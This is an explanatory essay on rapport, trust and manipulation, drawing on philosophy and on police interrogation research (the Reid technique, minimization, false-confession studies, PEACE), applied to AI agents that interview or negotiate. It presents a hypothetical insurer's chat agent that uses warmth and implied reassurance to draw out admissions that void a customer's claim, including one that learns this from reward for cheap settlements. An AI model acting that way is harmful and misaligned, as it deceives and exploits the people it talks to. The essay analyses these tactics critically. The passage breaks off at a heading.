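# Rapport and manipulation in AI agents that interview and negotiate

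## What rapport, trust and manipulation mean

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Some agents talk to people to interview them for a study, take down an insurance claim or negotiate a price. These agents have a reason to be friendly, because people tend to talk more freely to someone they get on with. But the friendliness may not be fair to those people, a concern police forces faced long before software companies did. The Reid technique, an American method that presumes guilt and aims at a confession, includes sympathetic questioning that has led innocent people to confess. PEACE, a British method that aims at a full and accurate account, also tells interviewers to build rapport, and has a much better record.

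Suppose a woman whose kitchen has flooded reports the damage to her insurer's chat agent. The agent asks how she is coping, tells her there is no hurry and plays along with her joke about the dog. She relaxes and writes for twenty minutes, mentioning among other things that the hose behind the washing machine had dripped since the spring. The insurer may have set up the agent to collect complete accounts so that it can pay valid claims quickly, or to keep customers chatting until they reveal something that voids the policy. The transcript could be identical in either case, so the woman can't tell which purpose the agent serves.

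### Rapport

The most common theoretical model of rapport in research on investigative interviewing comes from *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990). The model has three connected components: mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. Mutual attentiveness means that both parties are engaged with each other and with the same subject. Positivity is friendliness. Coordination is the smoothness of the exchange, which shows when the two parties don't talk over each other and gradually match each other's posture.

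The importance of each component changes as people get to know each other. Positivity matters most at a first meeting, when both sides want to make a good impression, and coordination matters more later. Old friends can argue and keep their rapport because they may still pay close attention to each other and coordinate a good deal. An AI agent that meets a person once therefore relies largely on positivity, which is also the component a language model can most easily produce on demand.

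The components of rapport are fairly easy to spot in an interview room. *How multiple interviews and interview framing influence the development and maintenance of rapport* (2023) describes how an accusatorial interrogation, which presumes guilt and aims at a confession, damages all three. Blocking denials ruins mutual attention, interrupting ruins turn-taking, and accusing the suspect ruins friendliness. An interviewer who lets the suspect finish does better on all three. Rapport itself is harder to measure. In two experiments the paper reports with mock suspects, an accusatory opening was associated with lower rapport scores on a questionnaire. The researchers had hoped to use unconscious mimicry of gestures as an objective measure of rapport, but it did not correlate with the questionnaire scores.

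Outside this three-part model, researchers use the word "rapport" inconsistently. In *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022) collected 228 publications that discussed rapport in interviews for legal or security purposes. Only 32 defined it, in 22 different ways. No attribute appeared in all 22 definitions. Positivity appeared in 15, some form of mutuality in nine, communication in seven, trust in five and respect in two. One definition amounted to "the relationship between interviewer and interviewee", and another allowed the relationship to be negative. They concluded that researchers should stop using the word loosely until the field settles what it covers.

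Seven of the definitions also counted a cooperative or productive interview as part of rapport. If cooperation is part of rapport, then the finding that rapport produces cooperation is true by definition, and no experiment could overturn it.

Sociologists who interview people for research similarly treat trust as part of rapport. Rao (2026), in *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies*, shows how methods texts and published studies conflate repeated contact, trust and honesty, as though each led to the next. Rao objects that these are separate. A person can feel at ease with an interviewer without trusting her, and more time together can sour a relationship as easily as deepen it. The sensible definition of rapport keeps only the three classic components, making it a working relationship marked by mutual attention, friendliness and smooth coordination. It need not include trust,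 and it does not indicate whether anyone told the truth.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his habits, not on his good will towards them. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while expecting that they will not.

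Baier treats trust as a relation with three places, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant well, because nobody entrusted her with the decor. The woman with the flooded kitchen has entrusted the agent with a candid account of what happened in her home, and it matters a great deal what the insurer thinks it may do with that account.

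A party is trusted when other people have a certain attitude towards it, and trustworthy when it is competent and willing to look after what they have entrusted to it. A party often has one without the other. A good swindler gets plenty of trust, for example, while an honest stranger may get none. Baier remarks that criminals have understood the varieties of trust better than moral philosophers have. More trust is also not always better. In her later Tanner Lectures, she argues that when the common enterprise is evil, the trust that helps it run is evil too, and decent people will want to destroy it.

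Trust-building means acts meant to make a person more willing to rely on the speaker, whether or not the speaker deserves it. The agent's kind words about the flood may build trust, but they are not evidence about the insurer. It is also unclear whether an AI agent has good will that anyone could depend on. Much of what the woman needs to know is about the company that wrote the agent's instructions.

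### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and charm is one of the hard cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgment. The first is charming a person into wanting to please you.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. By contrast, persuasion openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes options. People who discover that someone has manipulated them feel played because they realize they did not understand their own motives at the time. They can weigh an influence they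 know about along with other considerations, but not one that is hidden from them. On this view, lying is just one way to hide an influence, by planting a false belief.

Some manipulation is plainly visible to its target. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) uses an example from Anne Barnhill to argue against the hidden-influence view. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues anticipate such cases and suspect that the manipulator has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, which makes it only attempted manipulation. Klenk objects that whether a salesman has manipulated a buyer would then depend on how alert the buyer was, and buyers who were not alert enough would bear part of the blame. Lawmakers would also be tempted to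 educate the public instead of regulating salesmen.

A second account defines manipulation by its intended effect on the target's mind. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and those a person attends to should be relevant. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic. Peter has grounds for mild regret, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, works on him until he is angry with her, which Paul can do without lying.

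This account is useful for thinking about rapport because it does not condemn emotional influence as such. Someone who describes a famine vividly, so that the listener feels as much concern as the facts deserve, is moving a lever towards its proper setting. By the same reasoning, an agent that calms a frightened claimant so that she can remember what happened helps her, even though it gives her no argument for being calm.

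For Noggle, the ideal that counts is the influencer's own view of how the target ought to think and feel, just as lying depends on what the speaker believes. Gillian Brock put to him the case of a sincere advertiser who uses imagery and mood to sell a product that he thinks will make people happy. Noggle accepts that, on his account, the advertiser doesn't manipulate anybody, and compares him to an eccentric who preaches that the earth is flat, and who is wrong but not lying. Many readers will still feel that the advertiser's customers have a complaint. Noggle also concedes that observers can seldom establish what an influencer privately thinks is appropriate, and for that reason he doubts that blame or punishment can do much against manipulation.

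Klenk's own definition of manipulation does not require an intention to lead astray. A manipulator, he argues, wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method to bring it about, disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons for it to the target. The manipulator may believe that good reasons exist, but would have used the method anyway. Klenk first called this careless influence, but "careless" suggested laziness, and the typical manipulator plans with great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he therefore describes the manipulator as indifferent to whether the target sees the reasons.

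Parents steer small children with distraction, games and tone of voice because the children cannot yet follow the reasons. Klenk's definition counts this as manipulation, which is offered as a counterexample to it. Klenk accepts the result and argues that manipulation is not wrong by definition and that this kind is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it means that calling something manipulation no longer settles whether anyone should stop doing it.

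Whether the agent manipulated the customer with the flooded kitchen can depend on what the insurer intended. If the insurer made the agent chatty so that customers would reveal details that void their policies, this counts as manipulation on all three accounts. The aim is hidden, the insurer wants her to feel safe when caution would suit her situation better, and it does not care whether she sees any reason to volunteer the detail about the hose. But suppose nobody planned this, and the agent became chatty because engineers rewarded it for conversations that ended in cheap settlements. Noggle's account is then hard to apply, because it is unclear who meant to lead her astray. Susser and colleagues require intentional concealment, and there may have been none. Klenk's account still applies, since the company picked its method by results and ignored whether it showed customers any reasons.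 This is a considerable advantage of Klenk's account for judging systems that learn from outcomes.

A working definition can borrow from all three: manipulation is influence that works by getting round or weakening a person's reasoning instead of giving them something true to reason about. "Getting round" covers the hidden cases, and "weakening" covers the father's guilt trip. Some cases are still hard to classify. Dressing smartly for a job interview gives the employer almost no true information about the candidate's ordinary habits, yet hardly anyone objects. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, denies that the concept has sharp boundaries. He counts the small, non-rational ways people soothe each other's insecurities as manipulation, and he thinks social life would be much worse without them. Much of ordinary rapport consists of these gestures.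 Under the working definition, they are innocent as long as they leave the person thinking at least as clearly as before.

### The disclosure test

In a 1986 essay, Baier offers a way to examine a relationship without first knowing what anyone in it is thinking. She imagines a marriage in which the husband keeps his wife dutiful partly through her fear of his anger, while the wife relies on her skill at hiding what she does behind his back. Both may be behaving sensibly, but if either found out what the other was relying on, the arrangement would start to break down. She would look for ways to be less exposed to his anger, and he would begin to check on her.

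She concludes that, in general, a relationship of trust is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that "would be weakened by the knowledge that the other relies on them". Fear, ignorance and gullibility are normally such qualities, since people who learn that someone is exploiting their gullibility become less gullible. Love, concern for a common good and professional pride are not normally weakened in this way. A nurse who learns that her patients count on her pride in her work will, if anything, take more pride in it.

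For interviews and bargaining, the rule becomes a simpler disclosure test, which an agent passes if the person would still cooperate after learning who the other party is, what it wants and how it is trying to get it. If the insurer's agent told the woman that it asks about everything because complete claims are paid faster, and that it is being gentle because calm people remember more, she would probably carry on. She would close the window if it told her instead that relaxed customers tend to mention things that void their policies.

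The test leaves out part of Baier's original, which applies to both parties and suits relationships that last for years. She worried that her version barely applied to brief encounters between strangers, and most interviews are encounters of that kind. The test can also fail in two opposite ways.

People may object to a fact even when it is harmless. Klenk cites evidence that people dislike being kept unaware of how others treat them, even when they learn that they would be better off for it. Baier thought that examining the basis of trust can destroy it, even when that basis was sound. She also accepted that some ignorance is proper, as when citizens trust security services whose secrets they do not know. A claimant might walk away on learning that she is talking to software, even though the software was serving her well. It would be unwise to dismiss all such objections, however, because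 the party that judges a fact harmless is usually the one that would prefer not to mention it.

The opposite failure, in which people learn harmful facts and do not object, is more worrying. Baier's test assumes that a normal person has enough pride to resent others using her fear or ignorance. If that is false, she admits, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" may pass. Someone very lonely or very deferential may learn everything and carry on trusting. Expertise does not always help either. Klenk describes a marketing professional approaching thirty who sees more and more advertisements for baby products, knows exactly how the targeting works, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Disclosure does not help in her case because the influence does not depend on her ignorance.

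A failed test is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, or at least that somebody should give an explanation. The evidence that nothing is wrong is weaker when a test is passed, and it is weakest for the people who most need protection.

### Is all professional rapport a kind of pretence?

Some critics think the search for a boundary is misguided, because any rapport that a professional builds on purpose is already suspect. Crough, Dion Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the nature of rapport within suspect interviews*, coined the term "interrogative rapport" to distinguish police rapport from rapport in other professions. According to the 2023 paper on interview framing, they argue that this rapport is at least somewhat coercive even when the interviewer is respectful and presumes nothing. The interviewer builds it to get the suspect to talk, which may be against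 the suspect's interests.

Critics of social research make a similar charge. Jean Duncombe and Julie Jessop have asked whether researchers who use their social skills to gather data are faking friendship. Kara (2022) takes up their question in *Is it ethical to be friends with research participants?* with an invented case. A housebound and lonely woman agrees to be interviewed about the care she receives. The researcher is kind, laughs at her jokes and tells her a little about her own life. When the woman asks at the end whether the researcher will come again, the researcher looks at the floor and says she has very little free time.

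"Coercive" seems too strong a word for most of this. Susser and colleagues define coercion as leaving a person only one rational course of action. Friendliness alone does not do that, though being held in a locked police station might. But "instrumental" is accurate, and the critics are right that interviewers seldom dwell on it.

The best reply is that having a purpose is different from hiding one. Kara herself points out that nobody minds when people are polite to get a loan or a prescription, because both sides understand what the encounter is for. Similarly, when a detective says that he is investigating a burglary and wants to hear the suspect's account, the suspect knows why the detective is being pleasant. The 2023 paper adds that an information-gathering interview presumes nothing and aims at a full and accurate account, so the detective is looking for facts that clear the suspect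 as much as facts that incriminate him. The paper concedes that these principles do not stop a detective from presuming guilt and using rapport to confirm it.

Kara's case shows a limit of this reply. The researcher told the woman she was evaluating care services, but her friendliness looked like the start of a friendship, when it was going to end with the interview. So stating the purpose of an interview is not quite enough if the interviewer seems to promise more than they mean to give. Kara recommends aiming for respect instead of rapport, and showing some care at the end, for instance by telling the woman about a local befriending service. An AI agent that can be warm to thousands of lonely people at once, but can't spend time with any of them afterwards, has the same problem on a much larger scale.

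### Four questions for every case

Barnhill has suggested that applied ethicists often don't need an agreed definition of manipulation and can instead ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint. Four features account for most of the complaints above, and each can be turned into a question about a police interview, a negotiation or a chat log.

1. Does the person know who the other party is and what it wants? This is the core of the disclosure test, and it covers the limits of the relationship as well as its purpose. The housebound woman knew about the study and did not know that there would be no second visit.

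2. Does the other party state the consequences truthfully? A claimant can know that she is talking to her insurer's software and still have no idea that a remark about a hose could cost her the claim. False reassurance does the same damage as a false name, and a person can give it by tone alone.

3. Does the friendliness favour the truth, or mere agreement? Noggle's levers are useful here. Warmth that settles someone enough to remember clearly moves her towards a better state for answering. Warmth that rewards the answer the interviewer hoped for, and cools at any other, moves her away from it. The place to look is what happens when she contradicts the interviewer.

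4. Can the person refuse freely? Custody, debt or an urgent need for money can make refusal expensive before anyone has said a word. Rapport can raise the price further. An early account of manipulation by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describes a patient who doubts that a drug is the best course for him and agrees to take it anyway, because his doctor would be upset if he did not and he wants to stay on good terms.

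## The Reid technique and sympathy that leads to false confessions

American police began using sympathy in interrogations to replace violence. Until the 1930s they routinely beat suspects, kept them awake and cut them off from the outside world, a practice known as the third degree. In 1936 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of three Black men whom officers had beaten into confessing, and police departments began to rely on psychology. By the 1950s John Reid, a former Chicago policeman and polygraph examiner, had developed the best-known psychological method with Fred Inbau, a lawyer and criminologist. Reid's company still teaches the method. Its clients include insurance-fraud investigators as well as police, according to Flatwater Free Press' *A famed police interrogation technique led to infamous false confessions in Nebraska*.

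### From small talk to accusation

*A Description of The Reid Technique*, by John E. Reid and Associates, divides the process into three stages: fact analysis, an interview and, for some suspects, an interrogation. During fact analysis, the investigator reviews the evidence and chooses details to keep secret, such as how a burglar got in, so he can check a later confession against them.

In the interview, which the company calls the Behavior Analysis Interview, the investigator is supposed to stay neutral and accuse nobody. He begins with small talk about the suspect's job, the weather or a recent sports event. This builds rapport and shows him how the suspect normally sits, talks and makes eye contact, so that he can notice changes when the questions get harder. A suspect who is chatting out of politeness is unlikely to realize that the small talk has this second purpose.

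Next the investigator asks for the suspect's account and follows up on the details. He also asks 15 to 20 "behavior-provoking questions", such as what should happen to the person who committed the crime. The company teaches that truthful people usually name a stiff punishment, while a guilty person may say it depends on the circumstances. According to a Reid course outline from the Montana Department of Justice, investigators can also use the answers to find out what consequences the suspect fears most and how flexible he thinks they are.

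The investigator then decides whether to clear the suspect, keep investigating or begin an interrogation. Research gives little reason to trust the investigator's reading of behaviour in this decision. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary people can tell lies from truth only 54% of the time on average, that training and experience do not significantly improve their accuracy, and that answers to the behaviour-provoking questions do not predict guilt.

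John E. Reid and Associates replies in *Correcting Misinformation About the Reid Technique* (2025) that no single behaviour is unique to lying and that the facts of the case matter more than demeanour. Its example is a man who says he has not been to a murdered colleague's house for a month, although a neighbour's video shows him walking in on the day of the murder. Few people would object to interrogating him, but investigators often have no such video and are then more likely to rely on how the suspect behaved.

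The interrogation has nine steps, and the interrogator's tone changes between them.

| Step | What the interrogator does | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial confrontation | States that the investigation shows the suspect did it | Unfriendly |
| 2. Theme development | Offers a moral excuse for the crime | Friendly |
| 3. Handling denials | Cuts off or dismisses claims of innocence | Unfriendly |
| 4. Overcoming objections | Argues with the suspect's reasons why he could not have done it | Unfriendly |
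| 5. Procuring the suspect's attention | Draws back a suspect who has begun to withdraw | Mixed |
| 6. Handling the passive mood | Consoles a suspect who has stopped resisting and urges him to tell the truth | Friendly |
| 7. Alternative question | Offers a shameful and a forgivable version of the crime | Friendly towards the forgivable version |
| 8. Developing the details | Asks open questions about what happened | Neutral |
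| 9. Converting the confession | Puts the spoken confession in writing or on record | Neutral |

Douglas Starr, a journalist who took the company's course, gave a sample theme in KPBS's *Beyond Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2013). The interrogator tells a man accused of killing his wife that he fights with his own wife too, and that he doesn't know what he would have done the other night if the phone hadn't rung. Later, for the alternative question, the interrogator might ask a suspect whether he thought of the crime himself or let his friends push him into it, and either answer implies that he was there.

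The company calls empathy and understanding the "fundamental foundation" of the interrogation in a training tip reprinted by IFPO (2017), a body for security officers. But the sympathy gets much of its effect from the unfriendly steps around it. The interrogator flatly rejects a suspect's claim of innocence, then responds kindly if the suspect moves towards an admission. The friendliness therefore encourages the suspect to agree with the interrogator, whether or not the interrogator is right.

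### How an excuse becomes a promise

Minimization is psychologists' term for sympathy, excuses and face-saving themes that make an offence seem less serious. After an accusation that makes conviction look certain, the interrogator suggests why a decent person might have committed the crime, such as provocation by the victim or wages too low to live on. The suspect may conclude that the crime is not so bad and that he can expect a lighter punishment, even though nobody has mentioned sentencing. The milder answer to the alternative question, though still a confession, then looks like a way out.

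People constantly fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid, which linguists call pragmatic implication. For example, someone who hears that a flimsy shelf weakened under the weight of the books often remembers that it broke. This matters legally in interrogations because American courts generally exclude confessions that police obtain by openly promising leniency, but tolerate minimization.

In 1991, Kassin and McNall tested whether people infer leniency when a detective blames the victim. They edited the transcript of a real murder interrogation so that the detective promised leniency in one version, blamed the victim in another, and did neither in a third. Kassin and colleagues recount that readers of the version that blamed the victim expected a lighter sentence than readers of the third version, much as if the detective had promised leniency.

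Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession* summarizes six experiments in which Luke and Alceste studied how minimization works, with more than 3,300 participants. Moral excuses made the crime seem less severe and lowered the sentence that readers expected by about a third of a standard deviation. Appeals to honesty worked more directly, and 46% of readers mistook them for an outright promise of leniency. Warning readers corrected their expectations after an explicit promise but did not work properly after minimization, probably because they had no definite statement to discount.

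The inference also affects the advice people give. In *Pragmatic implication in the interrogation room*, juveniles and young adults heard a hypothetical interrogation and said whether the suspect should confess. They were about three times as likely to recommend confessing when the interrogator promised or merely implied leniency.

Those onlookers had nothing at stake, but something similar seems to have happened to Brendan Dassey, the Wisconsin teenager whose interrogation appears in the documentary *Making a Murderer*. Detectives befriended him and told him it was not his fault. Shortly after agreeing to confess to murder, he asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project. His guilt remains in dispute, but either way he badly misunderstood what confessing would mean for him.

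Kassin and colleagues cite two further findings which suggest that how pleasant an interview feels is a poor way to judge it. Fallon and Snook found that people inferred leniency from minimization but still rated it respectful, ethical and harmless. Vallano and colleagues found that minimization was especially effective at producing confessions when the interviewer had built rapport beforehand.

### Why innocent people confess

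Kassin and Wrightsman divided false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalized ones in 1985, and most researchers still start from their scheme.

In a voluntary false confession, someone comes forward without pressure from police, so an interrogator's kindness has little to do with it. About 200 people confessed to kidnapping Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. A more ordinary motive is to protect somebody else. *False Confessions* (Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski, 2024) cites a survey in which a third of Scottish prisoners said they had falsely confessed to police at least once, with more than 62% giving covering for another person as the main reason.

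People who make compliant false confessions know they are innocent but confess to escape the interrogation or to gain something, such as sleep or permission to go home. In New York's Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers falsely confessed after long interrogations. Each played down his own part and described the others as the main attackers, and each expected the police to let him go afterwards.

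In an internalized false confession, an innocent suspect comes to believe he may have committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dying in 1973. Police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. He began to doubt himself, then said it looked as if he had done it, and finally produced a vivid false memory of cutting her throat. Welner and colleagues, who defend much of current police practice, say that internalized confessions arise when a suspect distrusts his own memory and trusts that the police are there to help him.

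John Reid made his name with a case in which sympathy played a large part in producing a compliant false confession. In December 1955 Darrel Parker, a city forester in Lincoln, Nebraska, came home for lunch and found his wife Nancy murdered. After a week with few leads, the police sent for Reid. Flatwater Free Press describes him sitting knee to knee with Parker in a windowless room, stroking his head and suggesting that Nancy had been unfaithful. Parker, who was hungry and exhausted, eventually accepted this story and confessed to raping and killing her. He recanted the next day, but a court sentenced him to life in prison.

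Another man, Wesley Peery, had confessed to his lawyers, who could reveal it only after he died in 1988. Police had questioned Peery and given him a lie-detector test before they called in Reid. Nebraska exonerated Parker in 2012, with an apology and $500,000.

Besides showing kindness, Reid threatened Parker with the electric chair and jerked his head back when he turned away. The threats only gave Parker a reason to end the interrogation, while the suggestion about his wife let him confess as a wronged husband, which was easier than saying he had killed her for no reason.

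Innocence can also make people less careful. In a mock-crime experiment by Kassin and Norwick, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Starr says in his KPBS interview that people also want to seem nice, and asking for a lawyer feels rude.

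### What the exoneration figures can and cannot tell us

Kassin and colleagues report how common false confessions are in three registers of wrongful convictions. The Innocence Project, an American legal organization, records DNA exonerations. False confessions contributed to nearly 30% of those convictions, and to 61% of the ones for homicide. In the National Registry of Exonerations, which covers more than 3,600 American cases since 1989 and all kinds of evidence, 13% of the exonerated people had themselves confessed, and 23% in homicide cases. The new European register has 136 cases from 20 countries, and false confessions were involved in 37% of all cases and 52% of homicides.

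These figures don't measure how often innocent people confess. That would require knowing how many innocent people police interrogate and how many of them confess. The registers cover only overturned convictions and count how many included a confession. They leave out innocent people who were released before trial, pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, or are still in prison and haven't been cleared. The two American figures also differ slightly in what they count, because the Innocence Project includes cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the innocent person.

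The legal scholar Paul Cassell estimated in 1998 that false confessions lead to about one wrongful conviction in every 30,000 convictions. Leo and Ofshe replied that nobody could make such an estimate, because police did not record interrogations and most false confessions went unreported. Welner and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also regard the rate as an open question.

### The cheating experiment

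Laboratory experiments can provide information that the registers lack, because the researchers know who is guilty. In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005), Russano, Meissner and colleagues recruited 330 students for what they said was a study of individual and team decisions. They analysed data from 296, excluding those who saw through the set-up, wanted to leave or did not cheat when they were supposed to.

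Each student sat in a small, bare room with a woman who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. After a brief chat to build rapport, the experimenter told the pair to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty condition, the woman asked for help with one of the solo problems, and the student gave her an answer. In the innocent condition, she did not ask for help.

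The experimenter, who did not know which students had cheated, later returned and said both had given the same wrong answer to this problem. He accused the student of sharing answers, said the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and asked for a signed confession. If the student refused, he repeated the script up to three more times.

The researchers varied two tactics, so that each student faced one, both or neither. In minimization, the experimenter was sympathetic, offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was", and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. In the deal, the experimenter said that students who signed would keep their credit for the day and return for one session without credit. If they refused, the experimenter would call in the professor, and strongly hinted that this would be worse.

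| Condition | True confessions (guilty students) | False confessions (innocent students) | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

Diagnosticity is the rate at which guilty people confess divided by the rate at which innocent people confess under the same method. Guilty students were 7.67 times as likely to confess as innocent ones without either tactic, but only about twice as likely with both. Minimization alone raised the rate of true confessions by 35 percentage points and the rate of false ones by 12. Because the false rate tripled while the true rate did not quite double, a confession became weaker evidence of guilt.

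The exact ratios are shaky because each group had only about 37 students. The 6% stands for roughly two people, and one more innocent confession would have cut the top diagnosticity figure to below six. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference in how the tactics affected guilty and innocent students. It is much clearer that both tactics raised confessions overall. Since every student had the friendly chat at the start, the experiment tests the effect of adding excuses and deals to rapport, and isn't evidence against rapport itself.

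The students also rated how much pressure they had felt, from 0 to 10. Among innocent students, minimization raised the average from 3.45 to 5.24. Guilty students reported about the same pressure with or without it.

### More confessions that prove less

Suppose police interrogate 1,000 suspects, of whom 200 are innocent, and the suspects confess at the rates in the experiment. With neither tactic, 368 guilty and 12 innocent people confess, so about one confession in 32 is false. With minimization, 648 guilty and 36 innocent people confess. That is 304 more confessions, but one in 19 of the total is now false. Adding the deal leads 48 more guilty people and 50 more innocent people to confess, which raises the totals to 696 and 86 and makes about one confession in nine false.

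The odds that a confession is true equal the odds of guilt among the suspects multiplied by the method's diagnosticity. In the example, the odds of guilt are 4 to 1, so the odds that a confession is true are about 31 to 1 with neither tactic, 18 to 1 with minimization alone, and 8 to 1 with both. If half the suspects were innocent, the odds with both tactics would be 2 to 1, and a third of the confessions would be false.

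The earlier judgement that a suspect is lying therefore matters a good deal. An interviewer who is right 54% of the time about both liars and truth-tellers would reduce the share of innocent people in the interrogation room only from 20% to about 18%. Solid evidence would reduce it far more. A detective can see his confession rate rise, but he seldom learns which confessions were false, so he cannot tell that confessions have become less diagnostic of guilt.

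### The defence of the technique

John E. Reid and Associates denies that the technique causes false confessions. It blames interrogators who break the rules by making threats, promising leniency, denying suspects their rights or questioning them for too long. Welner and colleagues similarly describe officers who became so determined to get a confession that they abandoned professionalism. This explains part of what happened to Parker, since the company's current rules forbid the threats that Reid made. But Reid invented the method, and if he made such threats himself, it is hard to be confident that rules will restrain everyone he trained.

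In *Academicians Do Not Tell You the Whole Story* (2026), John E. Reid and Associates also objects that academics leave out the non-accusatory interview and wrongly claim that the technique suggests leniency. The company is right about the interview, and it does tell investigators never to promise leniency. But the same document tells them to blame another person or circumstance and to build the suspect up as "a good, honest hard-working person who made a mistake in judgment".

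Defenders answer that this is moral minimization, which concerns blame, and not legal minimization, which concerns punishment. Luke and Alceste's results are a serious problem for this distinction, because moral excuses alone led readers to expect shorter sentences. A suspect may miss the distinction even when the interrogator observes it. Inbau and his co-authors attribute such inferences to "wishful thinking" by suspects, but the readers in these experiments had no personal stake in the outcome.

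The best argument for the technique draws on what criminologists call neutralization, the excuses that offenders make to themselves. The company says that a guilty suspect has usually already justified the crime to himself, so a theme makes him feel that the interrogator understands, while an innocent person has no such justification and should be unaffected. This may well explain why themes work on guilty people, but it doesn't show that they are safe for innocent people, who can notice that confessing has begun to seem to have milder consequences even if the excuse doesn't fit them. The pressure ratings in the cheating experiment also count against the argument.

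The objection to student samples is harder to answer. Welner and colleagues point out that 23 of the 29 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis used students, and that breaking the rules of an experiment is nothing like facing a murder charge. Russano and colleagues accept that real suspects might confess less often because they have more to lose. But real interrogators can keep up the pressure for hours. Welner and colleagues add, correctly, that no experiment has shown that moral minimization makes innocent people confess to a major crime, though no ethics committee would allow such an experiment.

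Defenders could point out that the experimenter in the cheating study told students that signing was in their interest, which goes beyond a moral excuse. Luke and Alceste isolated the excuse, but they measured what readers expected, not whether anyone confessed. The case against purely moral minimization therefore depends on combining results from separate experiments with real cases that involved several pressures at once. This evidence is strong enough to make the tactic a bad risk, but it doesn't show how many false confessions the excuses cause on their own. Wicklander-Zulawski, another large training firm, stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

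### An AI agent that copies minimization

An AI agent could use minimization without lying. The insurer's agent might assure the woman with the flooded kitchen that old hoses drip in plenty of homes and that nobody would blame her, then ask whether she had been meaning to fix hers or had just forgotten. Either answer concedes that she knew about the leak. If her policy excludes slow leaks that the owner knew about, she could lose the claim, but the agent's manner has suggested that the detail is harmless. *Structural Police Deception in American Police Interrogation* argues that police interrogations rely on making suspects believe, falsely, that confessing is in their interest. The agent would be misleading the woman in the same way.

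She might also admit to something that isn't true. If she can't remember when the dripping began, she may find it easier to agree that she had noticed it than to argue with such an understanding interviewer. The insurer would collect more admissions, but each would be weaker evidence. If it counted only the admissions, it would conclude that the agent was improving.

She is under much less pressure than Parker was, because she is at home, she can end the conversation, and nobody is threatening her with the electric chair. But she thinks she is getting help with her kitchen, while a suspect in a police station at least knows he is in trouble.

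Forbidding the agent to promise payment would not solve the problem, since interrogators who use the Reid technique work under a similar rule. A general warning in small print might not help much either, if people treat it as Luke and Alceste's readers treated warnings about minimization. The agent would be fairer if it said, before asking about the hose, that a slow leak can affect what the policy covers, and it could still be kind about the flood. Some customers will then say less about their hoses, which an insurer has to accept if it wants to treat them honestly.

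## The PEACE method and rapport with a stated purpose

British police also questioned suspects mainly to obtain confessions until a series of wrongful convictions changed this. In the Confait case, three youths confessed to involvement in a 1972 killing in London, and the Court of Appeal cleared them three years later. *A European-wide survey of police officers' beliefs and perceptions on suspect interviews* (Schell-Leugers, Vanderhallen and colleagues, 2026) credits reforms after that case with making it compulsory to record suspect interviews. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) required police to tape the interviews, gave suspects a right to a lawyer and limited how long police could hold them without charge.

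Schollum (2017) recounts in *Bringing PEACE to the United States* that the Act did not at first change how officers were trained or how they asked questions. In 1989 and 1991, the courts quashed the convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six, who had spent about fifteen years in prison for IRA bombings after police coerced confessions from them. The tapes also let outsiders check more ordinary cases. John Baldwin reviewed 600 interviews in 1992 and found that many suffered from incompetence, assumptions of guilt, poor technique or unfair questioning. Banning bad tactics could not fix the incompetence, because officers still had to learn how to interview.

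In the same year, the Association of Chief Police Officers and the Home Office asked a team of experienced officers to design new training, with help from psychologists, lawyers and academics. The result was PEACE, which stands for planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarification and challenge; closure; and evaluation. After a pilot in four places that summer, police forces taught it first to officers with five to ten years' service and eventually to all operational officers in England and Wales. They also began to call the work investigative interviewing instead of interrogation.

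Australia, New Zealand, Norway and parts of Canada later adopted PEACE. Police in Norway had also obtained false confessions. In one case, a man confessed to murdering his cousin after nearly 180 hours of interrogation. He said he did not remember doing it, but "it must have been me because everyone says so". A court overturned his conviction in 1998.

### What a PEACE interviewer does

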